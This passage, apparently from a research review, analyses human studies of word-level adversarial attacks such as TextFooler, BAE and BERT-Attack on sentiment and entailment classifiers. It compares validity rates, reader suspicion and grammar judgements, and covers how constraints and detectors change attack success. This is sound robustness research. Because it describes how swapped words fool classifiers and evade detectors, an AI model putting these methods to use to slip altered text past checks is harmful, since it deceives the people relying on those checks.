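| Texts | Judgements in part 1 | Given original sentiment | Suspected | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 88 | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 205 | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 192 | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
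| FGA | 101 | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 226 | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 194 | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| SememePSO | 222 | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BAE | 233 | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 195 | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| All altered | 1,656 | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Unaltered | 1,890 | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – |

Reviews altered by the first four attacks did not differ significantly from the unaltered reviews on sentiment. For IGA and FGA, this is partly because readers made so few judgements. The test would probably have missed a drop of less than about eight percentage points.

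Readers also got the sentiment of 11% of the unaltered reviews "wrong", so the alterations can't be responsible for all 28% of the mismatches on altered ones. Suppose that a share f of the altered reviews really switched sentiment, and that readers recognised the new sentiment as reliably as they recognised the sentiment of unaltered reviews. The share given the original sentiment would then be

0.888 × (1 − f) + 0.112 × f,

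which equals 0.719 when f is 22%. But the questionnaire had no "can't tell" option. If the affected reviews had lost their sentiment instead of reversing it, and readers had guessed, the affected share would have to be 44%. The same two calculations give 4% and 7% for TextFooler, and 43% and 86% for BAE and CLARE.

Most of TextFooler's successes in this survey were therefore real mistakes by the classifier, even though its paraphrases were poor. They averaged 2.47 for preserved meaning, between "somehow" (2) and "almost" (3). Bad swaps often leave the sentiment unchanged, which supports the objection to Hauser and colleagues' estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid. The two surveys agree fairly well on preserved meaning. Both rank TextFooler highest, then PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, though PWWS and BERT-Attack are practically tied in this one.

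Readers found the texts produced by BAE and CLARE clearer than average and suspected them less often than most, but gave them the lowest scores for preserving both meaning and sentiment. This is expected, because both attacks take their candidate words from a language model's guesses at a hidden word. A test of naturalness alone would make these two attacks look better than PWWS, whose texts were the least clear but kept their sentiment more often.

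### Did readers notice the changes?

Readers suspected 999 of the 1,656 altered reviews and 405 of the 1,890 unaltered ones, so they were right about 70% of the time. Morris and colleagues' workers had almost the same accuracy with TextFooler on MR.

Readers were worse at finding the changed words. In the first part, readers who suspected a review could mark as many words as they liked, and they marked 45.28% of the changed ones. Marking unchanged words didn't lower this figure, so a reader who marked everything would have scored 100%. The second part avoided this problem by fixing the number of choices, and readers found 52.38% of the changed words. Judging by the breakdown, attacks had changed about 23% of the words in these reviews, so random choices would have found about 23% of the changed ones. Readers who guessed only among nouns, verbs and adjectives would have done better, because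 attacks seldom replace words like "the".

Suspicion depended heavily on how clear the text was:

| Clarity of altered review | Suspected |
|---|---|
| Not clear | 86.8% |
| Barely clear | 75.7% |
| Almost clear | 56.7% |
| Very clear | 25.5% |

When readers rated an altered review as very clear, they suspected it only slightly more often than they suspected unaltered reviews in general. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat lack of clarity as a strong reason for suspicion. That is plausible, but the same person rated the review's clarity and judged whether a program had altered it, so someone who already suspected tampering may have rated the review as less clear.

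### The amount of alteration and the reader's English

Readers found reviews with more changed words more suspicious, less clear and further from the original meaning. This helps FGA and IGA in the comparison because they never change more than 20% of the words, while the other attacks could change up to 40%. It also means the overall suspicion rate of 60% is probably too high for the texts that attacks usually produce.

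How much a text was altered had no significant effect on whether readers gave it the original sentiment. This may be because swapping one key word can reverse the sentiment of a short review. The lightly altered texts may include many such cases, since the survey used only successful attacks, and reversing the sentiment is an easy way to succeed with one swap.

Readers' proficiency in English made little difference to the sentiment they assigned either. Readers with limited proficiency gave the original sentiment 72.4% of the time, those with professional proficiency 72.6% and native speakers 70.7%. The professional group suspected 64.6% of altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for the limited group. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe this as better detection, but they don't report how often each group suspected unaltered reviews, so the professional group may have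 been more inclined to suspect any text. Native speakers reported added grammar errors most often, in 45.0% of cases, and the limited group least often, in 31.7%.

### Do grammar errors make readers suspicious?

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers suspected 44.6% of the altered texts in which they saw grammar errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none. Mistakes may therefore make a text seem more human, and the researchers conclude that perceived grammar errors are not a relevant criterion for naturalness. They suggest that people and automatic checkers differ on what counts as a grammar mistake.

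A simpler explanation may be that the results table's columns, headed "Yes", "No" and "Not sure", contain the raw answers to the question "Does the text respect grammar rules?" A "Yes" would then mean that the text is grammatical, and readers would have suspected 44.6% of the grammatical texts and 73.0% of the ungrammatical ones, as one would expect.

Other results in the same paper also make more sense this way round. Here are the published error rates for four of the attacks:

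| Attack | "Errors exist" (altered text alone) | "Errors added" (next to the original) |
|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 53.8% | 16.4% |
| BAE | 44.2% | 29.0% |
| TextFooler | 39.1% | 50.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 23.7% | 55.4% |

The attack with the most errors in one column has the fewest in the other, and the correlation between the columns across all nine attacks is −0.91. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn against comparing the columns because the two questions used different texts. But using different samples from the same attacks should only weaken the agreement between the columns, not produce a strong negative correlation. If the first column actually shows the share of texts that respect grammar rules, the columns agree, with CLARE's texts the most grammatical and BERT-Attack's the least in both.

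The results for more heavily altered texts support the same conclusion. The paper states that readers reported fewer errors in these texts, while LanguageTool detected more. If the readers' answers are reversed, both measures show grammar getting worse as an attack changes more words.

This is still an inference, because the researchers could have recoded the answers before making the tables. Dyrmishi (2024) repeats the original claim in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Machine Learning Security*, and the conference slides by Dyrmishi and colleagues show the same three percentages without restating the question. The questionnaire answers are public, in *ACL_2023_Human_Study_Adversarial_Text.7z* (Dyrmishi, 2023), and could show whether this happened, but the file description doesn't explain how they were coded. Until someone checks, the survey shouldn't count as evidence that grammar is irrelevant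 to naturalness.

The answers about added errors don't have this problem, because readers were asked directly whether the altered text introduced any. They said it did in 40.6% of cases. LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts, which fits with Chiang and Lee's finding that it misses most wrong verb forms.

### What later surveys found

Tonni, Faustini and Dras collected 3,715 ratings of sentences from the MR film-review dataset for *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025). They attacked BERT with TextFooler, BAE, a faster version of the Genetic attack and an attack that misspells words. Mechanical Turk workers saw one sentence at a time and rated it from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer had altered it).

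| Texts | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.05 | 17% |
| Genetic | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Misspellings | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% |

Overall, workers thought that 27% of the altered sentences were probably or certainly altered, less than half the rate in the 2023 survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Tonni and colleagues point out that the two surveys' results are closer if any rating above 1 counts as suspicion, because the rate for altered sentences is then 71%. But the rate for unaltered sentences also rises, to 61%, compared with 21% in the earlier survey. With either cutoff, the rates for altered and unaltered sentences are only ten points apart, compared with 39 points in the earlier survey.

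Several differences between the surveys could have contributed. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included many heavily altered texts. They also asked about grammar and clarity just before asking about suspicion, which probably made people read more critically. Tonni and colleagues' workers answered only one question, and a five-point scale let them express mild doubts without calling a sentence altered.

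The newer ratings are also very noisy. Three workers rated each of 315 sentences, and their ratings differed from the median by an average of 0.61 points, on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1.33. Three people picking ratings at random, in the same proportions as the workers overall, would have scored about 0.70. The workers can't have shared much intuition about the sentences, though Tonni and colleagues see some in their ratings. Careless workers are probably not the whole explanation, because three of the researchers' colleagues, all native English speakers, did no better on a sample of 75 sentences, scoring 0.65. The same check isn't possible for the 2023 survey, since almost all of its texts have only one judgement of suspicion.

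The surveys also differ on which attack is more noticeable. Readers suspected TextFooler more than BAE in the 2023 survey, but the later ratings reversed that order. Tonni and colleagues say they aren't sure why. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) supports the earlier survey, but it had only two evaluators, who found BAE's texts more natural and TextFooler's more likely to keep the correct class.

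Tonni and colleagues tested eleven automatic similarity scores and found that they barely predicted how suspicious readers found a sentence. The strongest correlation with the ratings was −0.14. They then trained a model on the ratings, which reached a correlation of 0.515, and added it to TextFooler as an extra constraint. In a small test of 23 sentence pairs, readers chose the new version as the human-written one in 18 cases. The researchers had picked sentences that the original TextFooler handled particularly badly, so the improvement may be smaller on other sentences.

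In a second study, *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025), people compared TextFooler's texts with the originals and rated them from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average was 2.94 for 603 film-review sentences and 2.82 for 1,800 customer reviews. These scores are near the middle of the scale, like the earlier survey's 2.47 out of 4 for meaning. Customer reviews with a changed name, such as "the us and china" becoming "the us and porcelain", averaged 3.12. Wrong word forms and foreign words had no significant effect, and the three kinds of change together explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings.

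### Beyond short reviews

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only English texts of up to 50 words, and only for sentiment. Their results may not carry over to news topics, where a story can still be recognisably about sport after many clumsy swaps, or to entailment, where changing one noun can change the correct answer. The researchers suggest that grammar may matter more to readers of formal writing.

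Participants in the surveys by Dyrmishi and colleagues and by Tonni and colleagues all knew that some of the texts were altered. Ordinary readers usually get no such warning and may notice less, but neither survey tested this. Tonni and colleagues tested a stronger warning in a smaller survey, telling workers that most of the sentences were altered. The average rating rose only slightly, from 2.35 to 2.60, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

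Dyrmishi and colleagues' argument that unnatural texts are not a serious threat where people check them depends partly on how common altered texts are. Half of the reviews in the first part of their survey were altered. If only one review in a hundred were altered and readers kept the same standards, about 97% of the reviews they suspected would be genuine. A website that relied on such readers would have to reject a fifth of its genuine reviews to catch 60% of the altered ones.

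Changes are probably harder to find in longer texts. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, people with academic writing experience tried to find which paragraph of a research paper an attack had altered. They knew the paper had been altered but still found synonym swaps difficult to detect.

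## Can people write better examples than the algorithms, and why do the studies disagree?

In the surveys described so far, people judged texts that programs had altered. For *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues also had people alter the texts. The participants fooled the classifier on only about half of the reviews, and many of the changes that fooled it also changed the review's sentiment, even though people know what a word means in its sentence, which synonym lists and sentence encoders get wrong.

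### The experiment

The target model was RoBERTa, fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews, with an accuracy of 93.8%. The researchers hired 43 workers on Mechanical Turk and led them through four tasks, each with four reviews:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write a review with a given sentiment that the model recognises | 90% |
| Write a review that the model gets wrong | 80% |
| Make the model misclassify an existing review by replacing words | 86% |
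| Do the same while keeping the meaning and grammar intact | 49% |

The first three tasks were practice. For the fourth, the researchers had 170 altered reviews after discarding two because of technical errors. Workers could replace words but not add or delete any. After each round of changes, the screen showed the model's new prediction and confidence. It also highlighted the words whose replacement with an "unknown" marker changed the model's confidence most. Workers had to submit at least 15 rounds per review. They took 111 minutes on average, although the researchers had expected the whole session to last less than an hour.

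The researchers then ran TextFooler, SememePSO, the replacement-only version of BAE and a faster version of Genetic on the same 170 reviews. From each worker's attempts, they kept the first version that fooled the model or, if none did, the version that lowered the model's confidence most. A new group of 120 participants rated the texts' sentiment from 1 to 5, and another 120 rated their naturalness on the same scale. Each text received an average of 3.55 ratings. An average sentiment rating above 3 counted as positive and one below 3 as negative.

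### How many successes were real mistakes by the model?

Multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of its successes that kept their original sentiment gives an approximate valid yield, the share of attacked reviews on which the model made a real mistake:

| Altered by | Success rate | Successes that kept their sentiment | Valid yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |
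| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |

People come last, but with 170 reviews, the differences between people, BAE and Genetic could be due to chance. The gap between these three and the other two attacks is far too large to be due to chance.

The yields are probably a little too high, because the researchers excluded 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3, about 7% of the nearly 1,200 they had planned to have rated. If these texts were spread evenly and all counted as failures, TextFooler's yield would fall from 92% to 86% and people's from 28% to 26%. They may well have been more common among the human examples, whose sentiment ratings moved by an average of 1.15 points, compared with 0.28 for TextFooler's.

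When people failed to fool the model, 90% of their texts kept the original sentiment, compared with 58% when they succeeded. This suggests that many succeeded by breaking the rules. They could see immediately whether they had fooled the model, but not whether the review still read as negative. The researchers also gave the task to academics with experience in language processing, who fooled the model even less often than the crowdworkers, perhaps because they followed the rules more strictly.

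People also had far fewer attempts than the programs. TextFooler can test hundreds of versions and keep the rare one that fools the model without changing much, while a worker who has tried a dozen may settle for a cruder change. People might do better than they did in this experiment if they had more time or feedback on sentiment.

### Naturalness, grammar and effort

The remaining results are mixed. The grammar column below covers all altered reviews, and the other columns cover only successes that kept their sentiment:

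| Altered by | Words changed | Fall in naturalness (5-point scale) | Reviews with added grammar errors | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 8.4% | 0.67 | 56.5% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 5.4% | 0.17 | 22.4% | 140,956 |
| BAE | 4.0% | 0.20 | 92.4% | 293 |
| Genetic | 6.9% | −0.16 | 37.1% | 3,558 |
| People | 7.5% | 0.50 | 34.7% | 10.9 |

Raters found Genetic's texts slightly more natural than the originals. None of the four programs differed significantly from people on naturalness, but this is weak evidence that they did equally well, because fewer than 50 human examples had both fooled the model and kept their sentiment. The confidence interval for the difference between people and Genetic runs from a large advantage for Genetic to a very small one for people. The only significant differences among the examples that met both conditions were that TextFooler's texts lost more naturalness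 than Genetic's and SememePSO's.

The researchers used LanguageTool to count grammar errors and found an average of 10.8 in the unaltered reviews, 11.2 in the human versions and 15.0 in BAE's. BAE's count is probably higher because BERT splits rare words into pieces, and this version of BAE sometimes inserted a piece as if it were a whole word. In one review, it changed "dullest" to "liest". LanguageTool detects non-words like this much more easily than wrong verb forms, so its counts may exaggerate how much worse BAE's grammar is than that of the other attacks.

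The researchers consider people much more efficient than the programs because people needed only 10.9 queries. That figure leaves out the queries used to compute the highlights, one per word, or about 215 for an average IMDB review. If the website computed the highlights once per review, people used about 226 queries, still less than half of TextFooler's 515, which include those it uses to rank the words. If the website updated the highlights after every round, people used about 2,400. Even without the highlights, it would be hard to run the attacks with as few queries as people use, since TextFooler would run out long before it had ranked the words of a typical review.

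### How people chose their words

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) reanalyzed the same data in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* to see what people had done differently. They kept only texts whose sentiment had not changed, whether or not these fooled the model.

The programs tended to replace common words with rare ones, such as "annoying" with "galling". The words TextFooler removed were typically about 12 times as common in the model's training data as their replacements, while for people the ratio was less than two. Hauser and colleagues had found the same pattern in TextFooler's attacks on Yelp reviews, where the median replaced word occurred 4,240 times in the training data and the median replacement 19 times. A model can learn little about what a word implies from so few examples, so the swap removes a useful clue and adds almost no information.

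People chose words that carry sentiment more often than the algorithms did. In their successful examples, 24.0% of the replacements were in a standard list of positive and negative words, compared with 14.3% for TextFooler and 5.3% for BAE. People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of any algorithm except Genetic, as measured by counter-fitted embeddings. But their successful replacements were further from the originals than their unsuccessful ones, so people apparently had to change the meaning more to fool the model.

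The highlights seem to have helped. People were more likely to fool the model when they replaced words that strongly affected its prediction, though the correlation was modest (0.26). Most of the fall in the model's confidence came in the first six rounds, which suggests that 15 rounds were enough for most workers to use up their best ideas.

### From "dullest" to "neatest"

One of the 170 reviews calls a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen", recommends it to people who have trouble sleeping, and praises only some electric planes. TextFooler changed only "dullest" to "neatest", and RoBERTa switched its prediction from negative to positive.

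Raters gave the altered review an average sentiment of 1.0, the lowest possible score, compared with 1.9 for the original. They could see the rest of the review and probably took "neatest" as sarcasm or a slip. Judged by their ratings, the model made a real mistake. But "neatest" is nearly the opposite of "dullest" in this sentence, and nobody asked to compare the two words would say that the swap preserves the meaning.

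The follow-up by Mozes and colleagues lists similar cases. For example, TextFooler changed "worst" to "greatest", SememePSO changed "amazing" to "terrible" and people changed "bad" to "great", all in reviews that kept their overall sentiment. A long review usually expresses its opinion many times, so reversing one word needn't change its overall opinion.

### Why TextFooler is 93% valid in one study and 4% in another

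Researchers use the word "valid" for two different things. Dyrmishi and colleagues call an altered text valid if it is label-preserving, Hauser and colleagues only if every swap is meaning-preserving. TextFooler does far better when people judge the class:

| Study | What people judged | What counted as valid | TextFooler's valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues | Whole IMDB reviews | Average rating on the original side of the scale | 93% |
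| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews of up to 50 words | Reader chooses the original class | 85.9% |
| Hauser and colleagues | Single swaps in 11-word fragments | Every swap rated at least "somewhat agree" | About 4% (estimate) |

The sleepy review shows how one text can pass the first two tests and fail the third. An 11-word fragment around the swap would read "of the one of the neatest movies i ve ever seen". The fragment leaves out the jokes about naps, so it looks like praise, and a worker who saw it next to the original would have to reject it.

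The gap widens as texts get longer. In the human-versus-machine study, TextFooler changed 8.4% of the words, or roughly 18 in a review of average length. Hauser and colleagues' workers accepted only 24% of its swaps, but even if they had accepted 90%, they would accept all 18 swaps in a review only 15% of the time. Readers might still easily recognise the review's sentiment.

The choice of test changes the valid yield just as much. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, TextFooler fooled BERT on 90.5% of the Yelp reviews. If 4% of those successes are valid, its yield is just under 4%, compared with 92% from sentiment ratings on IMDB. As in the larger survey, most of TextFooler's successes seem to be real mistakes by the model.

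The studies also used different datasets, models and raters, but these differences can't be the main reason they disagree, because the same split appears within a single survey. Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers usually recognised the class of TextFooler's reviews but gave them middling scores for preserved meaning. Hauser and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and earlier ones to how the question is worded and how the text is shown. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who only had to say whether a review was positive or negative weren't comparing two texts.

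### Even studies with the same test can differ

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) defines a "real" attack success rate, which is like the valid yield but counts only successes that readers think preserve the original meaning. Five people rated each pair of texts from 1 to 4, and a pair passed if its average rating was at least 2.5. Up to 70% of the examples failed, but that still leaves many more valid examples than Hauser and colleagues' estimate.

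Part of the reason is that Herel and colleagues had people rate whole texts and set a low pass mark. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible rating) to 1 (the best), their pass mark is 0.50, compared with 0.67 for Hauser and colleagues and 0.75 for Morris and colleagues. TextFooler averaged 0.57 on this scale in Morris and colleagues' survey, so a typical TextFooler example could pass by Herel and colleagues' standard and fail by the other two.

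Class judgements can produce low figures too. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a set of adversarial examples for several language tasks and report that around 90% of the examples from existing attacks either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. For TextFooler on SST-2 film-review sentences, the success rate fell from 95.4% to 9.0% after filtering, which looks like a valid yield one tenth the size of the 92% on IMDB. But people rejected only a small part of what was lost:

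| Reason for rejection | Share of TextFooler's examples |
|---|---|
| Did not also fool two other models | 63.6% |
| Changed more than 15% of the words | 11.1% |
| Fewer than four of five people agreed on a class | 10.6% |
| People agreed on a different class | 5.4% |
| Accepted | 9.4% |

The largest group of rejections has nothing to do with meaning, because an example that fools only one model can still be a good one. Human annotators saw only a quarter of the examples and accepted 37% of those. That is still well below 93%, but the annotators had to agree almost unanimously. The earlier filter may also have lowered the figure. If a swap really turns a negative sentence into a positive one, all three models are likely to change their answers, so the examples that fool all three probably include more such swaps than TextFooler's output as a whole.

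Some papers ask annotators only about the class but present the results as evidence about meaning. For *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators predicted the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap. The predicted sentiment stayed the same for 85% of the original examples and 71% of those the attack constructed, and the paper reports these figures as "semantic similarity". The human-versus-machine study has a milder version of this problem. Its abstract uses the phrase "semantics-preserving word substitutions", and the workers were told to preserve the meaning, but the raters checked only sentiment and naturalness.

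### Which test suits which claim

The right test of whether a classifier makes mistakes is to have people classify the whole altered text, along with some unaltered texts for comparison. The altered text doesn't have to be a faithful paraphrase. RoBERTa was wrong about the sleepy review whether or not "neatest" is a good substitute. For the same reason, the finding that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid doesn't by itself establish that BERT is robust, which is what the title of Hauser and colleagues' paper claims. Arguably a classifier shouldn't have to cope with nonsense, and some of TextFooler's output is close to that, but the test should then be whether readers can still understand the text, and most of them could still tell which class it belonged to.

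A claim that synonyms or harmless rewording can fool a model needs the stricter test of meaning. Jin and colleagues made this claim for TextFooler, but the evidence on its word swaps contradicts them. A model that changes its answer when "dullest" becomes "neatest" relies too heavily on one strongly worded phrase. That weakness is less surprising than changing its answer when "film" becomes "movie", and a developer would probably fix it differently.

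How to test a security claim depends on what the attacker needs to preserve. A fake restaurant review may only need to keep its sentiment, but a false news story also has to stay believable. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe an altered fake-news article that got past a detector but contained invented names such as "Donald Hobo". The article is still fake news, so its class hasn't changed, but hardly anyone would believe it. No attack in their survey was best on every criterion, so the ranking of attacks also depends on what the attacker wants.

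Changing one noun can change the correct class in textual entailment, so the two tests should give more similar results there. The 93% for long film reviews is therefore a poor guide to how many of TextFooler's successes on SNLI or MultiNLI are real mistakes. In *Adversarial GLUE*, annotators accepted only 22% of the TextFooler examples from MultiNLI, compared with 37% from SST-2.

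## How often do models still fail when the rules are enforced?

Morris and colleagues measured how often BERT fails on substitutions that preserve meaning by using TFAdjusted, their stricter version of TextFooler. TFAdjusted uses the same search but requires a word similarity of at least 0.9 instead of 0.5, a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and no new errors detected by LanguageTool. TextFooler's sentence threshold of 0.878 can't be compared with 0.98, because TFAdjusted computes sentence similarity with a version of BERT instead of USE.

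The success rate against BERT fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset:

| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (sentences from Rotten Tomatoes) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Morris and colleagues also print the results for ten randomly chosen MR sentences. TextFooler fooled BERT on nine of them and TFAdjusted on one. Some of TextFooler's successes were plainly unfair, as when a film that was "hardly memorable" became "just memorable". TFAdjusted succeeded by changing "some clever bits" to "some clever traits" in a lukewarm review. BERT was already unsure about this review, and the change moved it from 61% confidence in "negative" to 57% confidence in "positive".

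Even a success rate of 5% to 14% adds many errors relative to the few BERT makes when nobody attacks it. If its clean accuracy was what Jin and colleagues reported, TFAdjusted raised its error rate from 3% to 8% on Yelp, from 9% to 22% on IMDB and from 14% to 23% on MR.

Some of these extra errors may not be valid. Workers' ratings of whether TFAdjusted preserved the meaning averaged about 4 out of 5, so some texts must have scored lower. Morris and colleagues report that none of the texts contained new grammatical errors, but the method guarantees this result, because TFAdjusted rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds one. LanguageTool misses many errors, and it has particular trouble with MR, where the text is all lower case and already split into words and punctuation marks.

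### Which rule matters most?

Morris and colleagues removed TFAdjusted's rules one at a time and measured the success rate again:

| Rule removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

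(The paper gives two slightly different figures for TFAdjusted on MultiNLI, 14.3% and 14.8%.)

The word threshold made by far the largest difference. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than TextFooler, even though the altered reviews still had to reach a sentence similarity of 0.98 and pass the grammar check. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that sentence encoders often give antonyms the same scores as synonyms. A high sentence threshold is therefore weak evidence that an attack preserves meaning.

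Removing the grammar check raised the attack's success rate by less than two points, even though LanguageTool found new grammatical errors in 61% of TextFooler's Yelp texts. The two similarity rules had probably already excluded most of the swaps that LanguageTool would have caught, and removing one rule at a time can't show how much the rules overlap.

### Comparing searches under the same rules

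In Jin and colleagues' paper, TextFooler had a higher success rate than the population-based Genetic attack. But TextFooler also had looser rules, including a minimum word similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.75. Morris and colleagues separated the two explanations by running both search methods under the same rules, against BERT on 1,000 MR sentences:

| Rules | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
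|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did better than TextFooler's search under both sets of rules, so TextFooler's apparent lead came from its looser rules. Changing the rules moved the success rate by more than 80 points, compared with one to four points for changing the search.

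TextFooler's success rate on MR is 91.1% here but 86.6% in the paper's main results. Morris and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the lower figure matches the results in Jin and colleagues' paper, so it may have been taken from there rather than from a new run.

Under the strict rules, the gap between the searches is only 1.4 points, which is too small to establish that the genetic search is better in general. It does prove that the greedy search missed successful substitutions on at least a dozen sentences, because the genetic search found them under the same rules.

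The query counts also show that TFAdjusted had few replacements to try. An MR sentence has about 20 words, and ranking them takes about one query per word, which leaves roughly six queries per sentence for testing replacements.

### Raising the thresholds step by step

Hauser and colleagues tried several combinations of thresholds for TextFooler. They always compared the altered text with the original, so that the meaning couldn't drift a little with every swap. The sentence scores in this table come from USE:

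| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The success rate keeps falling as the thresholds rise, so the figure for BERT's robustness depends on the threshold at which the researchers stop. If the rate had levelled off, that would have suggested that only good swaps were left. Hauser and colleagues consider even the last row "not particularly strong", and Morris and colleagues raised the threshold for words to 0.9.

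Hauser and colleagues also required a word similarity of at least 0.5 from three attacks that normally have no such rule:

| Attack | AG News, usual rules | AG News, with word rule | Yelp, usual rules | Yelp, with word rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 65.0% | 16.4% | 92.2% | 33.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 20.7% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 0.3% | 31.5% | 0.4% |

BAE's success rate fell sharply because the rules left it almost no substitutions to try, so the drop isn't evidence that BERT is robust. BAE can use only words that BERT predicts for the gap, and few of these are also close to the original word and pass the sentence check. TextFooler, which already requires substitutes to be close to the original word, still fooled the same model on most of the Yelp reviews.

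### Requiring the text to look natural

A similarity threshold doesn't test whether a text reads naturally. In *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) trained a BERT classifier, which they call an anomaly detector, to tell altered texts from unaltered ones. They trained it first on ordinary texts and copies with attack-style edits, whether or not the edits fooled a model, and then on ordinary texts and actual adversarial examples. The attacks had to keep the detector's estimated probability that a text was adversarial below 0.5.

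These are the success rates against BERT:

| Dataset | TextFooler | TextFooler with detector | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 80.5% | 35.2% | 84.7% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 61.0% | 31.4% | 87.2% | 11.5% |
| IMDB | 86.6% | 40.4% | 87.5% | 18.9% |
| MultiNLI | 86.5% | 38.3% | 89.8% | 15.2% |

RoBERTa and a related model, ELECTRA, gave similar results on MR. With the detector in place, TextFooler succeeded on 34% to 36% of texts against the three models, and BERT-Attack succeeded on 14% to 17%.

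Wang, Bao and colleagues conclude that pretrained models are less fragile than earlier papers claimed, and say that a small portion of undetectable examples remains. But that portion isn't small for TextFooler, where it is at least a third of the texts. They also didn't test any gradient-based attacks.

No human readers judged these texts, and people may notice different things from the detector, which learned to recognise the output of particular attacks. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers suspected TextFooler's and BERT-Attack's texts about equally often, whereas the detector eliminated about half of TextFooler's successes and more than three quarters of BERT-Attack's. A text can also pass the detector even if its meaning has changed.

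The experiment also shows that discarding bad examples after an attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. On IMDB, the detector flagged 83.6% of the adversarial examples that TextFooler produced without the new limit. Discarding these would have cut the attack's success rate to about 14%. When examples had to pass the detector during the search, TextFooler often found another version that did, and its success rate was 40%. Searching this way helped BERT-Attack less, and on MR it didn't help at all.

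### AdvGLUE, a benchmark filtered by people

This problem affects the success rates reported for AdvGLUE, the benchmark from Wang, Xu and colleagues' *Adversarial GLUE* paper. They used many methods to attack texts from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, then filtered the results, first automatically and then with human annotators. To qualify, annotators had to get at least 85% of 20 ordinary examples right.

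After filtering, no attack had a success rate above 11% on any task. Wang, Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that existing attacks are bad at producing high-quality examples. BERT could fail more often than this, because the attacks didn't search for another example when their first one failed a filter.

On average across the word-level attacks, including one that makes typos, the automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of the examples, depending on the task. Annotators then rejected 53% to 71% of those they reviewed. Later papers still repeat the figure of around 90% invalid examples. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a study of Tibetan, cites it as the reason human annotation is indispensable. The annotators' rejection rates alone are high enough to support that conclusion. The Tibetan study uses a stricter rule, requiring every annotator to rate a text 4 or 5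 for acceptability.

AdvGLUE's annotators judged only each text's class, so some accepted texts still read badly. In one, BERT-Attack replaced "less" with "smaller", producing "far smaller funny than the original".

The benchmark also contains misspellings, rearranged sentences and examples written by people. Plain word replacements make up only about a quarter of its 4,978 test texts. These are the scores of four models, including ALBERT, another relative of BERT:

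| Model (largest version tested) | GLUE | AdvGLUE, all texts | TextFooler's texts | BERT-Attack's texts | SememePSO's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
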